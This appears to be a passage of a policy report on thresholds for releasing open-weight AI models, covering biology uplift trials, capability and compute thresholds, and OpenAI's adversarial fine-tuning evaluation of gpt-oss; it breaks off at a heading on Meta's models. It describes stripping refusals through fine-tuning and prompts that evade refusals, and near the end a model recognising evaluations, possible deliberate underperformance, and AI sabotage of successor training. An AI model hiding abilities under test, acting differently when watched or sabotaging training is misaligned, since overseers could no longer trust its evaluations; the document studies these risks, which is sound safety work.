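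Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that people familiar with Meta's plans described them in terms of marginal risk, saying the company wanted to make sure the open versions of its next models added no new levels of safety risk. In October the company released the weights of a model with 816 billion parameters. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) states that the model met the release thresholds of the company's renamed framework. The announcement does not compare the model's dangers with those of any earlier model.

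### What the biology studies measured

Researchers have tried hardest to measure uplift in biology, where the work began with a dispute over baselines. In 2023 Anjali Gopal and colleagues asked volunteers to pose as attackers and question two versions of Llama 2, one of which they had fine-tuned to remove its refusals. The altered version gave some volunteers much of the information they wanted about a pandemic virus. Critics replied that this information was already on the internet. The study showed that the safeguards were easy to remove and that the model then answered, but without a comparison group limited to web search, it could not show that the answers made an attack more likely.

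Two studies published in early 2024 added the missing comparison group, people who had only the internet. In one, the research organisation RAND had twelve small teams each plan a biological attack in one of four scenarios. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two language models. Each member could spend up to 80 hours over seven weeks. Experts scored how workable the plans were and found no statistically significant difference between teams with and without a model.

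OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned them to answer questions about the stages of creating a biological threat using either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. The biologists assigned to GPT-4 used a version that did not refuse to answer dangerous questions. Graders scored the answers for accuracy out of 10. On average, biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant.

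Kapoor and colleagues cited both results as evidence that language models added little to web search, and suggested that information might not be the main obstacle. The studies were too small to rule out a moderate effect, especially RAND's, which had only four teams for each set of tools. They also tested 2023 models on planning and answering questions, and participants did not have to carry out any laboratory work.

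President Biden's executive order of October 2023 asked the Commerce Department to report on the risks and benefits of widely available model weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published the report in July 2024. NTIA used marginal risk as its standard so that open models would not face stricter rules than other technologies with a similar balance of risks and benefits. In the chapter on biological and chemical weapons, *Public Safety*, NTIA accepted that people could fine-tune open models on specialised data, which might increase the danger. But it found that what open models offered beyond closed models and search engines "remains unclear".

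NTIA concluded that there was too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and be ready to act, if necessary by restricting access to weights. It also warned that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to distribute another. Assuming otherwise allows small increases in risk to add up over successive releases.

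NTIA's recommendation puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. That is reasonable if monitoring is good enough to reveal warning signs before the first seriously dangerous release, while the government can still act. If the signs appear afterwards, the government can restrict only later models. A government that restricts too early can change its mind, though it will have lost some of the benefits of open release in the meantime.

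Later studies found much larger effects on written and computer-based tasks. In a small trial that Anthropic reported in May 2025, people planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored 63 per cent with its model Claude Opus 4 and 25 per cent with only the internet. Anthropic released the model with stricter safeguards. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 10 novices from subjects such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, and 47 with scientific or technical backgrounds did longer programming tasks. Across eight sets of tasks, participants with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Participants with language models also beat the experts on three of the four sets with expert scores.

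About 90 per cent of the participants also reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. This affects the choice of baseline. If novices can get such help from closed models, those models have already raised the risk, and an open-weight model of the same strength adds less risk than a comparison with web search suggests. Both advocates of open release and people who want stricter rules for closed models could use this finding.

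Laboratory results have been less dramatic. Earlier trials of practical work had at most about ten participants or lasted only a short time. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks relevant to work with viruses. The researchers registered their analysis plan before they knew who had been in which group. Of the participants with language models, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 per cent of those with only the internet, a difference that chance could easily explain. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that a model made success about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that the model hindered people.

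Language models now add to what web search provides for knowledge and planning, though the claim that they add nothing was defensible in early 2024. Whether they help novices carry out the physical work is still open, and the models in the trial are more than a year old. People usually expect little help there because of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and seldom write down. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on this idea, citing a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb.

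These trials compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet, so they estimate the largest of the possible marginal risks. None of them measures what an open-weight model adds to the closed or open-weight models people already have. Such a trial is hardly feasible when the added capability is small. Researchers would need about 9,500 people in each group to detect a rise in the success rate from 6 to 7 per cent by the usual statistical standards.

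## Where the line is drawn: capability, computing power or distance from the frontier

Most proposals draw the line at something easier to observe than the danger a model would add, because nobody can run a trial with thousands of people before every release. A capability threshold restricts models that can do a particular dangerous thing, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. A compute threshold restricts models that took more than a certain number of calculations to train. A relative threshold restricts open-weight models that come too close to the best closed ones. The same model can be allowed under one kind of threshold and restricted under another.

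### Capability thresholds

The most detailed capability thresholds are in the safety policies of the large closed developers. The table below compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, July version), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which governs Google DeepMind's models, and the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI was rewriting in August. OpenAI's "Critical" level, which is above "High", calls for safeguards even during development.

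| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Could "significantly help" people with basic technical training make and use a catastrophic weapon. A higher threshold covers models that replace a world-leading specialist in designing new weapons | High: "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices creating known threats. Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a threat from start to finish without human help | Gives people with low to medium resources enough "uplift in reference scenarios" to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
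| Cyber | No threshold | High: automates whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or finds and exploits useful flaws. Critical: does this for unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help | Gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add severe expected harm |
| Automated AI research | Could replace all the company's researchers and research engineers at a comparable cost, or AI progress doubles in speed | High: worth a good mid-career engineer to every researcher. Critical: fully automated research, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". A higher level covers models that could replace any Google team working on AI capabilities |

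Automated research is on all three lists because a model that greatly speeds up AI development could bring the other dangers before anyone has prepared for them.

The companies wrote these policies mainly to decide how to protect closed models, but the policies also affect open release. At its biology thresholds, Anthropic wants developers to make a strong argument that stolen weights would not make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Publishing the weights gives everyone what a thief would have taken, so a model that needs this protection cannot safely be open. Google makes the connection explicitly, recommending a level of security for each threshold because anyone who has the weights may be able to remove the safeguards. But it allows itself to publish weights above a threshold if it judges that the benefits "outweigh the risks".

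Capability thresholds refer directly to the danger and can differ between fields, but words such as "significantly" and "severe" leave a lot to the judgement of whoever applies them. Anthropic admits that its threshold for automated research "has proven difficult to operationalize". The company defines a doubling of progress as two years' worth of improvement in one. If computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold total gain, a doubled year would bring an 81-fold gain.

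Staff then raised a harder case, in which AI tools greatly speed up research but other obstacles slow it down by the same amount, so overall progress stays steady. Anthropic decided in July that this would not cross the threshold, because the steady trend might well continue. Another company could reasonably decide that such powerful tools are dangerous in anyone's hands, whatever the overall trend. Anthropic had already revised this threshold in April, and it revised the one for new biological weapons in May.

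Companies also disagree about which capabilities belong on the list. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, although its chief executive names them among his main worries about powerful models. Experts studying the same risk may also be assessing different tools. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) compares two reports on AI and biological weapons. The US National Academies of Sciences studied specialised tools for tasks such as protein design and found that they could not yet produce a pandemic pathogen on their own. RAND studied general language models and warned that they were quickly approaching expert performance in biology. Both reports found that making a weapon still took considerable expertise, but RAND's was much more urgent. A threshold written for general language models could miss a small, specialised model that is more dangerous.

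### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold avoids most of these judgements. For a standard language model, a common approximation is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the pieces of text in the training data, each about the length of a short word. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the 10²⁵ above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, but much of its network is divided into 896 "experts", and it uses only 16 of them for each token.

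Developers can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, and a regulator can check the figure against records of chip use. A compute threshold also exempts most universities and startups without anyone having to test their models. Lawmakers value this certainty more than companies do when they assess danger themselves. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company complies with the law, depends on legal compute thresholds, while its Preparedness Framework does not.

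A fixed threshold for computing power becomes looser over time because developers can train a more capable model every year with the same number of operations. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* (July 2026) reports Moonshot's claim that a new design and better training methods made Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor, K2. A developer with K3's methods would therefore need only about 40 per cent as much computing power for the same result. After three improvements of that size, a model that once took 10²⁶ operations to train would take about 6.4 × 10²⁴ and fall below a threshold of 10²⁵, with its capabilities unchanged.

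Distillation weakens the threshold further, because the formula counts only the operations used to train the new model, not those used to train the stronger model it learned from. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, also weaken it. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that advances in reasoning can produce new capabilities "without as much training" as earlier methods. Users can also get better answers by letting a model work for longer, and a count of training operations excludes that extra computation.

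Regulators could lower the threshold as efficiency improves, but it would then cover smaller and smaller developers, including those it was meant to exempt. They could instead count "effective compute", which is the number of operations multiplied by a measure of efficiency. Under its 2024 policy, Anthropic used effective compute to decide when to retest its models, with a full assessment required after every fourfold increase or after six months of other improvements. But estimating efficiency requires comparing how well models perform, which brings back some of the testing that a compute threshold was meant to avoid.

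Compute works better for choosing which models to test than for deciding which to forbid. Özcan and colleagues call size an imperfect but useful indicator, and note that some of the ten most downloaded open-weight text models were about 400 times larger than others. Testing them all equally would be wasteful. Even this use has critics, such as Brooks (2025), who complains in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* that laws exempt models below "arbitrary thresholds" and expose developers above them to unpredictable liability. A threshold that led only to a test, with a clear standard for passing, would answer much of this complaint.

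### Relative thresholds and Lambert's buffer

Nathan Lambert, who wrote the Interconnects article, used to work on the open Olmo models and thinks people have exaggerated the risks of open weights. He believes that even releasing the weights of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that had caused months of alarm in the United States, would do relatively minor harm. But he thinks the best models should be closed at first. He calls it an "incredibly safe equilibrium" when people can use them only through a controlled service for several months before similar open-weight models appear.

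Lambert argues that the next models will be much stronger and that it is getting harder to measure everything a new model can do. If the first model to reach a new level is open, he says, everyone discovers its dangers at the same time as the people who want to exploit them. Keeping that model closed gives time to study it and to strengthen whatever it threatens. He calls the gap between closed and open models a "natural buffer".

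He opposes heavy restrictions on open weights and does not propose a law to enforce the gap. He thinks nobody can effectively ban a digital product, least of all for criminals. Like Amodei, he does not expect an American ban to stop attackers, and he adds that the best American models would still refuse many cybersecurity tasks. He also fears that a ban would make people think they no longer needed to prepare.

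Someone who did want to turn the buffer into a rule could write it like this. If F(t) is the capability of the best closed model at time t, and m is the length of the buffer in months, then an open release is acceptable when:

capability of the open model ≤ F(t − m)

This rule does not require agreement on which capabilities are dangerous, and it adjusts automatically as technology improves. But it only delays each capability. After m months, an open model is allowed to do anything the best closed model can do today, even help people make a pandemic virus. Lambert accepts this and expects open-weight models to cross every important capability threshold "eventually and regardless of legality".

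The value of the gap between frontier and open-weight models depends on what defenders can do with the time. Lambert estimated that the gap had fallen to between three and five months, and said that even nine would be very short. A few months may be enough to repair software, but not to produce a vaccine. Faster AI progress would make this worse, though comparing capabilities would not show it. If progress doubled in speed, a five-month gap would contain ten months of improvement at the old rate. Open-weight models would look further behind, but defenders would have no more time.

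The rule also makes what open developers may release depend on the decisions of closed companies. If those companies kept their best models for internal use, outsiders would not know where the frontier was. If they released a dangerous model, an equally dangerous open one would become acceptable a few months later. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, makes a similar criticism of OpenAI, which released gpt-oss partly because it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. The paper calls this standard a "moving target".

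The gap also varies by task. A 2024 study by Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that open-weight models were between 5 and 22 months behind the frontier. If a rule required a five-month lag, a model could meet it in biology but not in programming.

Brooks rejects the buffer for a different reason. If open-weight models must always stay behind, anyone who needs the best model has to rent it from one of a few companies, which he compares to feudalism. Lambert shares some of this concern and wants the gap to stay small because fine-tuning an open-weight model is of little use if closed models are already far better.

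### Why closed models can have a higher limit

A capability can be acceptable in a closed model and unacceptable in an open one because the closed model's safeguards stay in place. Suppose that g is the danger a model would add with no safeguards, and s is the share of that danger that its safeguards remove. The model is then acceptable if:

g × (1 − s) < T

Safeguards on an open-weight model stop almost none of the danger from anyone willing to remove them, so the model's danger without safeguards has to be below the threshold. If a closed model's safeguards stop 90 per cent of the danger, its danger without them can be up to ten times the threshold. If they stop only half, it can be up to twice the threshold. How much stricter the rules for open-weight models should be therefore depends on how well closed models are protected, and weak safeguards on closed models are a reason to lower their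 limit too.

OpenAI's response to Astra is one example of those safeguards. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on August 7 that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, strengthened the protection of the weights, and set up monitors that read the model's reasoning and can trigger a security response. By September 1 it had concluded that Astra met the Critical definition, and it was preparing to release the model with stronger safeguards. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), the monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed.

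The benchmarks for open-weight models should differ most from those for closed models where the main danger is misuse by outsiders, as in biology. The difference is smaller for dangers that arise inside the company. For example, Anthropic has a separate threshold for AI systems that could carry out sabotage, and it expects this threshold to matter first for systems that AI companies use heavily themselves. Such a system might tamper with the training of its successors, and keeping its weights secret would not prevent that.

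A company's approval of a model for closed use does not necessarily cover open release. Under OpenAI's policy, releasing a model's weights can require a new assessment even if the model has not changed.

### The tiered scheme in *Beyond the Binary*

So far a model has been either open or closed. Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, propose several levels of access between the two. Most models would still be open to everyone. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but was clearly useful to science, only researchers with verified credentials could download it. They compare this to medical databases such as the UK Biobank, which gives approved researchers access to sensitive health data under security rules.

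Other researchers could use a sandbox, a controlled environment where they can experiment with a model without getting its weights. The think tank's researchers also accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any level of open access. A model could become more widely available later if better safeguards made that safe.

They give no numerical thresholds and want government AI safety institutes to develop them with experts in fields such as biology and chemical weapons, because formal international standards take too long. To show why common standards are needed, they point out that Anthropic treated its Opus 4 model as a possible biological risk while DeepSeek released an open-weight model that scored higher on general benchmarks. General benchmarks do not measure biological danger, so this does not prove that DeepSeek's model was more dangerous, but it does show that outsiders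 had no common test for comparing the two.

The level for verified researchers is the hardest to maintain, since a single leak would turn it into an open release, as happened with the first LLaMA. If each of 500 researchers had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of leaking the weights, through carelessness or theft, the chance of at least one leak would be:

1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 92 per cent

With 20 researchers it would be about 10 per cent. Restricted downloads can therefore work for small groups, but weights would probably leak from a programme large enough to replace open release for most scientists. Sandboxes avoid this problem because the weights stay with the developer, but the developer then decides which experiments are possible.

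### Who draws the line where

Few people in the debate draw the line precisely enough for others to apply it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, is one of the firmest critics of powerful open-weight models. He thinks nothing can make a sufficiently capable model safe if its weights are open, but he does not object to open-weight models too weak to be dangerous.

| Who | What the line depends on | Where it falls |
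|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Capability, with mandatory tests before release | At "sufficiently capable" models, with less capable ones exempt |
| Ryan Greenblatt | Expected deaths and expected benefits | Where the costs of release outweigh the benefits |
| Lambert | Distance from the frontier | Several months behind the best closed models |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | Capability without safeguards | Where a model becomes dangerous once users remove its safeguards |
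| Özcan and colleagues | Capability and demonstrated safety | At several levels, which safety institutes would define |
| Brooks | Evidence of unacceptable risk | Nowhere in advance, because models are open by default |

Brooks comes closest to opposing any line, but he accepts restrictions on technology designed for crime or with no other plausible use. He would allow restrictions on general-purpose models only if the risk is unacceptable and less burdensome measures would not reduce it.

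### The burden of proof

Every threshold needs a default rule for models that nobody can confidently place above or below it. One option is to require developers to show that their models are safe. Anthropic recommends that any developer in the industry whose model reaches a threshold make "a strong argument" that catastrophe will not become significantly more likely. It thinks outside bodies should eventually decide which developers must do this and whether their arguments are good enough, while sparing smaller developers unnecessary work. Özcan and colleagues similarly want models to be open only when there is "credible evidence" that developers can manage the risks.

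Brooks, who used to run public policy at Stability AI, would put the burden of proof on the regulator. He argues that an estimate of risk should account for how confident anyone can be in it, as well as for probability and severity. Governments do not restrict speech, groceries or electricity because of speculation, and he thinks they should treat AI the same way. A rule that requires proof of safety also favours closed companies, because they can point to controls that an open developer cannot have.

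A simple calculation shows what each side has to assume. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, L the loss from releasing a dangerous model, and B the benefit lost by withholding a safe one. Withholding the model is better if:

p × L > (1 − p) × B

If L is 99 times as large as B, this is true whenever p is above 1 per cent, so a regulator would not need to show that danger was likely. Supporters of putting the burden on developers usually think L is enormous and permanent. Brooks would answer that nobody knows p well enough to use it this way, and that B includes the harm of making whole economies depend on a few companies. His argument is most convincing when the evidence of danger is weak. In August 2025 he wrote that even the best models gave criminals only negligible advantages, a claim that is hard to maintain after OpenAI's findings about Astra.

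The two sides agree on more than their slogans suggest. Brooks says governments could, if necessary, require developers to have their models independently tested before release, share the results with government institutes, and explain their decisions in writing. He compares this to the openness regulators expect in health care and the nuclear industry. But regulators in those industries can also refuse permission when a company has not shown its product is safe.

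The disagreement is therefore mostly about what happens when tests are inconclusive, as OpenAI's were on August 7. The company tightened security because it was uncertain, and decided 25 days later that Astra had reached the Critical level. Under Brooks's default, an open developer with the same results could have published the weights on August 7. But if the later tests had cleared the model, a rule requiring proof of safety would have delayed a harmless release, and a small developer might not have been able to afford those tests.

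## How a laboratory shows that a model is below the line: OpenAI's gpt-oss

On August 5, 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, after testing whether an attacker could make the larger one exceed the "High" threshold in its Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2025) described them as the company's first open models since GPT-2. OpenAI had postponed the release indefinitely in July over security concerns, according to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*. The larger model has 117 billion parameters and fits on one data-centre chip. The smaller one needs 16 gigabytes of memory, about what a good laptop has.

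OpenAI's release of gpt-oss is the clearest case so far of a frontier company publishing a model's weights because its own tests showed the model was below its threshold. OpenAI explained the decision in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) and in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, a paper by Eric Wallace and colleagues at the company.

### The imagined attacker

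Wallace and colleagues studied how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the model. Developers of earlier open-weight models, including Google and Meta, had reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, but that rate is a poor measure of risk once users can remove the refusals. On a set of long questions about creating biological threats, for example, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it declined to answer. A modified version that did answer scored higher than OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

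OpenAI assumed an attacker who has technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget of a million dollars or more, but who cannot build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. It then acted as that attacker, using its most effective training methods. It made a version of gpt-oss that almost never refused requests, and further versions with extra training in biology or hacking. It published only an outline of the procedure and kept the modified weights private.

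The imagined attacker could spend a sum of the same order as the cost of training the model. OpenAI used 2.1 million chip-hours to train gpt-oss-120b, which would cost $4.2 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. Few criminals have that much money or can hire people with OpenAI's skills. If OpenAI could not get the model over the threshold, most attackers using similar methods should fail too.

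The study left out automated AI research, the third danger the framework covers. Wallace and colleagues thought the model was far from the framework's High level in this area and that a little extra training was unlikely to change this.

### How OpenAI decided what counts as High

No written test directly measures the help to novices that defines High in biology, so OpenAI used the scores of human experts as rough markers. It also compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that it had already judged to be below High. The reasoning was:

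modified gpt-oss ≤ o3 < High

This is only as reliable as the earlier verdict on o3, which was a difficult judgement. METR (2025), an independent AI evaluation organisation that reviewed OpenAI's method, describes o3 as close to the High threshold. o3 had scored above the expert baseline on three of the four biology tests that OpenAI used at the time.

For biology, OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. It used a version of o3 without refusals and special prompts to get around refusals in the Chinese models, but it did not give the Chinese models extra training. This may have made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was, which would have weakened OpenAI's case for release.

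### Results in biology

The tests covered knowledge, planning and the ability to diagnose failed experiments. Most of the questions were harmless in themselves but served as proxies for skills an attacker would need.

| Test | Human score | How the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% (estimate for experts) | Modified gpt-oss scored higher |
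| Multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63% (expert at the 80th percentile); 80% (experts' consensus) | All models beat 63%, and none beat 80% |
| Virology troubleshooting | 40% (average) | All models scored higher |
| ProtocolQA: errors in published laboratory protocols | 42% (median expert) | All models scored lower |
| TroubleshootingBench: errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% (expert at the 80th percentile) | All models scored lower |

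The models were good at answering questions about biology but poor at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Extra training aimed at this weakness did not bring gpt-oss up to the experts' level. In the paper, the modified model scored one point above o3 on the tacit-knowledge questions and below it on OpenAI's other biology tests. In the model card, o3 leads on the tacit-knowledge questions too. The paper's results come from a near-final version of gpt-oss, and the researchers warn that the two sets of numbers are not exactly comparable.

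SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests with OpenAI. On average, the modified gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data, which contained about half as much biology-related text as that of o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. The two models did about equally well on the biology tests, so the filtering seems to have achieved little. Casper and colleagues note that other teams have had much better results with filtering, so its effect may depend on how a developer does it.

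The absolute claim about biology therefore rested mostly on the two tests of laboratory procedures. One outside reviewer recommended leaving ProtocolQA out of the criteria because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI refused, replying that the test gave a unique safety signal and that dropping it would leave a major gap. Both points are reasonable, but they show how narrow the evidence was, since without ProtocolQA, o3 would have passed the expert marker on every original test. TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI built for this study, strengthened the case because its questions came from procedures that were not online, so the models could not have memorised them.

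Even low scores on both tests do not establish whether a novice could make a weapon, because someone who cannot find an error from a written description might find it while working in the lab.

### Results in hacking

OpenAI tested hacking ability with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver exploits a weakness in a program or system to find hidden text. A model passed a challenge if at least one of 12 attempts succeeded. On professional-level challenges, the version of gpt-oss with extra training in hacking scored three percentage points below o3. The retrained version did slightly better than the unmodified gpt-oss, but the difference was within the margin of error.

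A harder test used five simulated computer networks, where a model had to plan and carry out an entire attack. No model succeeded on any of them without help. Wallace and colleagues expected that a human professional would complete all five, but they had no human scores for either kind of hacking test.

The extra training did so little partly because the original model never refused in these tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Wallace and colleagues also found that most failures had little to do with hacking. The model wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools, and abandoned promising approaches.

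A score of zero can hide a small chance of success. If a model succeeds in a share p of its attempts, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

OpenAI ran 30 trials for each test. A model with a 2 per cent chance of success per attempt would fail all 30 more than half the time, but an attacker who could try 200 times would almost certainly succeed. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional capture-the-flag challenge to solve 75 per cent of them. They thought that many attempts could be feasible for a well-resourced attacker who privately searches publicly available code for flaws, but would probably deter one who has to stay unnoticed on a live system.

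### Two arguments for release

OpenAI concluded from the tests that gpt-oss stays below High in biology and hacking even after hostile training, and that releasing it would not significantly advance what open-weight models could already do in biology. The first conclusion compares the model with a fixed threshold, while the second compares it with existing open-weight models to measure marginal risk.

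The release decision depended on the High threshold, and the comparison with other open-weight models could not have replaced it. If gpt-oss had been far better at biology than any other open-weight model but still below High, OpenAI's framework would have allowed the release, because it requires strong safeguards only from High upwards. If both gpt-oss and Kimi K2 had reached High, the framework would have required safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk, and nobody can guarantee that such safeguards stay on downloaded weights. Wallace and colleagues also want developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because small increases in risk can add up over a series of releases.

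The comparison with other open-weight models is still useful in case OpenAI is wrong about the threshold. If the tests understate every model's ability by the same amount, gpt-oss might reach the High threshold without OpenAI knowing, but it would still rank the same relative to the other models. Releasing it would then add little to a danger that already existed. OpenAI made this comparison only in biology. In hacking, it compared gpt-oss only with o3, so if it was wrong about the threshold there, it had no evidence about what other open-weight models could do.

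The models available for comparison also changed during OpenAI's study. At first DeepSeek R1 was the main open-weight rival, and SecureBio found that the modified gpt-oss generally did better. Then Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out, and OpenAI found in follow-up tests that they were competitive with the modified gpt-oss. Within weeks, these releases had strengthened the case for releasing gpt-oss. But both the original and the modified gpt-oss were still significantly better than the other open-weight models on TroubleshootingBench, and Wallace and colleagues accept that the release may add "a small amount of net-new biorisk capabilities".

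### What the outside reviewers could check

METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang reviewed the method before the release. OpenAI showed them a draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data, and answered their questions for an hour. OpenAI says it acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 the reviewers had marked as urgent. The changes included more training on finding errors in laboratory protocols and a clearer separation between questions a model refused and questions it could not answer.

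METR has described the limits of its role in unusual detail. OpenAI asked only for suggestions it could carry out within 14 working days. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release it. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review and approve METR's account. OpenAI asked METR to remove one passage comparing the published paper with a confidential draft. METR says its conclusions stayed the same.

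METR counted five of its six urgent recommendations as implemented. The sixth asked OpenAI to state clearly what would make a model High, for instance which expert scores it would have to beat. OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process" that also considers threat models and available safeguards. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it did not share them or explain how it set them.

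The most serious gap in the evidence for gpt-oss is that outsiders cannot see the threshold the scores had to stay below. They can see the scores and judge whether OpenAI tried hard to raise them, but they cannot tell how close the model came to the threshold or whether it moved. METR suggested giving the current thresholds to the public or to outside reviewers before each round of tests, which would take little effort.

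### How the tests could be wrong

A better attacker might get more out of the model than OpenAI did, so "worst case" may be too strong a term for what OpenAI measured. The company answers that it tried several other techniques. In biology, letting the model answer many times and taking the most common answer did not help. In hacking, none of the alternatives added more than four percentage points. But Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that their training data was fairly small and contained no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws. Their tools were simple, although other researchers had got better results from systems in which one model delegates tasks to others. They also did not try restoring the biology text that OpenAI had filtered out. They doubted that this would bring quick gains, but could not rule it out.

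OpenAI's choice of attacker also left out some possibilities. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for legitimate work and then publishes the result. Someone with few resources could then download the improved version without needing a million-dollar budget. OpenAI treated this case as outside the study.

A model might also do worse on a test because it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI does not list this among the limitations. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, found that a near-final version of Meta's Muse Spark recognised evaluations more often than any model it had previously observed. In some cases the model wrote in its reasoning that it should behave honestly because it was being evaluated. This finding is about behaviour, and hiding an ability would be a different problem. OpenAI's method gives some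 protection against hidden abilities, because extra training that rewards correct answers works against deliberate failure. The protection is weaker where the training did little, as in hacking. A model that was holding back could also give up on promising approaches, but OpenAI's explanation that gpt-oss was simply not very good at long tasks is more plausible for a model of its strength.

The result also becomes less reliable over time. The tests show what OpenAI could do with gpt-oss in the summer of 2025, but anyone who kept a copy can use it with newer tools and cheaper computing power. OpenAI writes in the model card that its scores for capture-the-flag challenges are probably lower bounds because better tools and techniques could raise them substantially. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open-weight models might eventually reach High. They called for new ways to keep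 users from training models for dangerous tasks and for more investment in society's defences, but only the defences could lower the risk from copies already downloaded, and only if they arrived in time.

Finally, OpenAI wanted to release gpt-oss, and it both set the High threshold and judged whether the model had reached it. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not. The ICLR machine-learning conference later accepted the paper, but its reviewers judge the quality of research and have no say over a release.

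OpenAI's treatment of GPT-5, a closed model that it released the same month, shows why it matters who does the grading. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5's reasoning version could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but took the precaution of treating it as High. Placing gpt-oss below High is consistent with that decision if gpt-oss was clearly weaker, and its scores against o3 suggest that it was not as strong as OpenAI's newest models. But OpenAI's incentives also differed. It could still sell GPT-5 with added safeguards after calling it High, whereas calling gpt-oss High would probably have meant cancelling the release.

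The tests could also overstate the danger, because a company that trains a model on similar tasks may raise its scores without making it much more useful to a criminal. It was reasonable to conclude from the published evidence that gpt-oss added little to the risk from other open-weight models. The evidence that it was below High was weaker, because it depended on a few written tests and a line that OpenAI had not published.

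### What OpenAI and Google released afterwards

OpenAI later published gpt-oss-safeguard, two open-weight models in the same sizes as gpt-oss. According to heise online's *OpenAI Releases New Open-Weight Reasoning Model*, they specialise in classifying content for safety purposes. A model that applies a company's content rules raises fewer new concerns than a stronger general assistant.

OpenAI's newer general models could not pass the way gpt-oss did. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) treats all three models in the family, including Luna, the cheapest, as High in both biology and hacking. If OpenAI follows its own framework, it cannot simply publish the weights of any of these models, though it could still train a weaker one for open release.

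Google still releases open-weight Gemma models alongside its closed Gemini models. Gemma 4 comes in five sizes, the largest with 31 billion parameters, and Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* lists versions with and without training to follow instructions. The versions without it are raw text predictors, so refusals cannot be their main safeguard, and their safety has to come from what they are unable to do.

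Google's Frontier Safety Framework is well suited to judging whether an open-weight model is below the line. It defines its thresholds as the capabilities at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody adds protections, and an open-weight model will be without them. But Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* page gives only a short safety statement next to its lists of benchmark scores, with far more information about how well the models write code than about how far they are from a dangerous threshold. Gemma's small size makes it less likely to be dangerous but does not show that it is below the threshold.

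### Meta's Muse models

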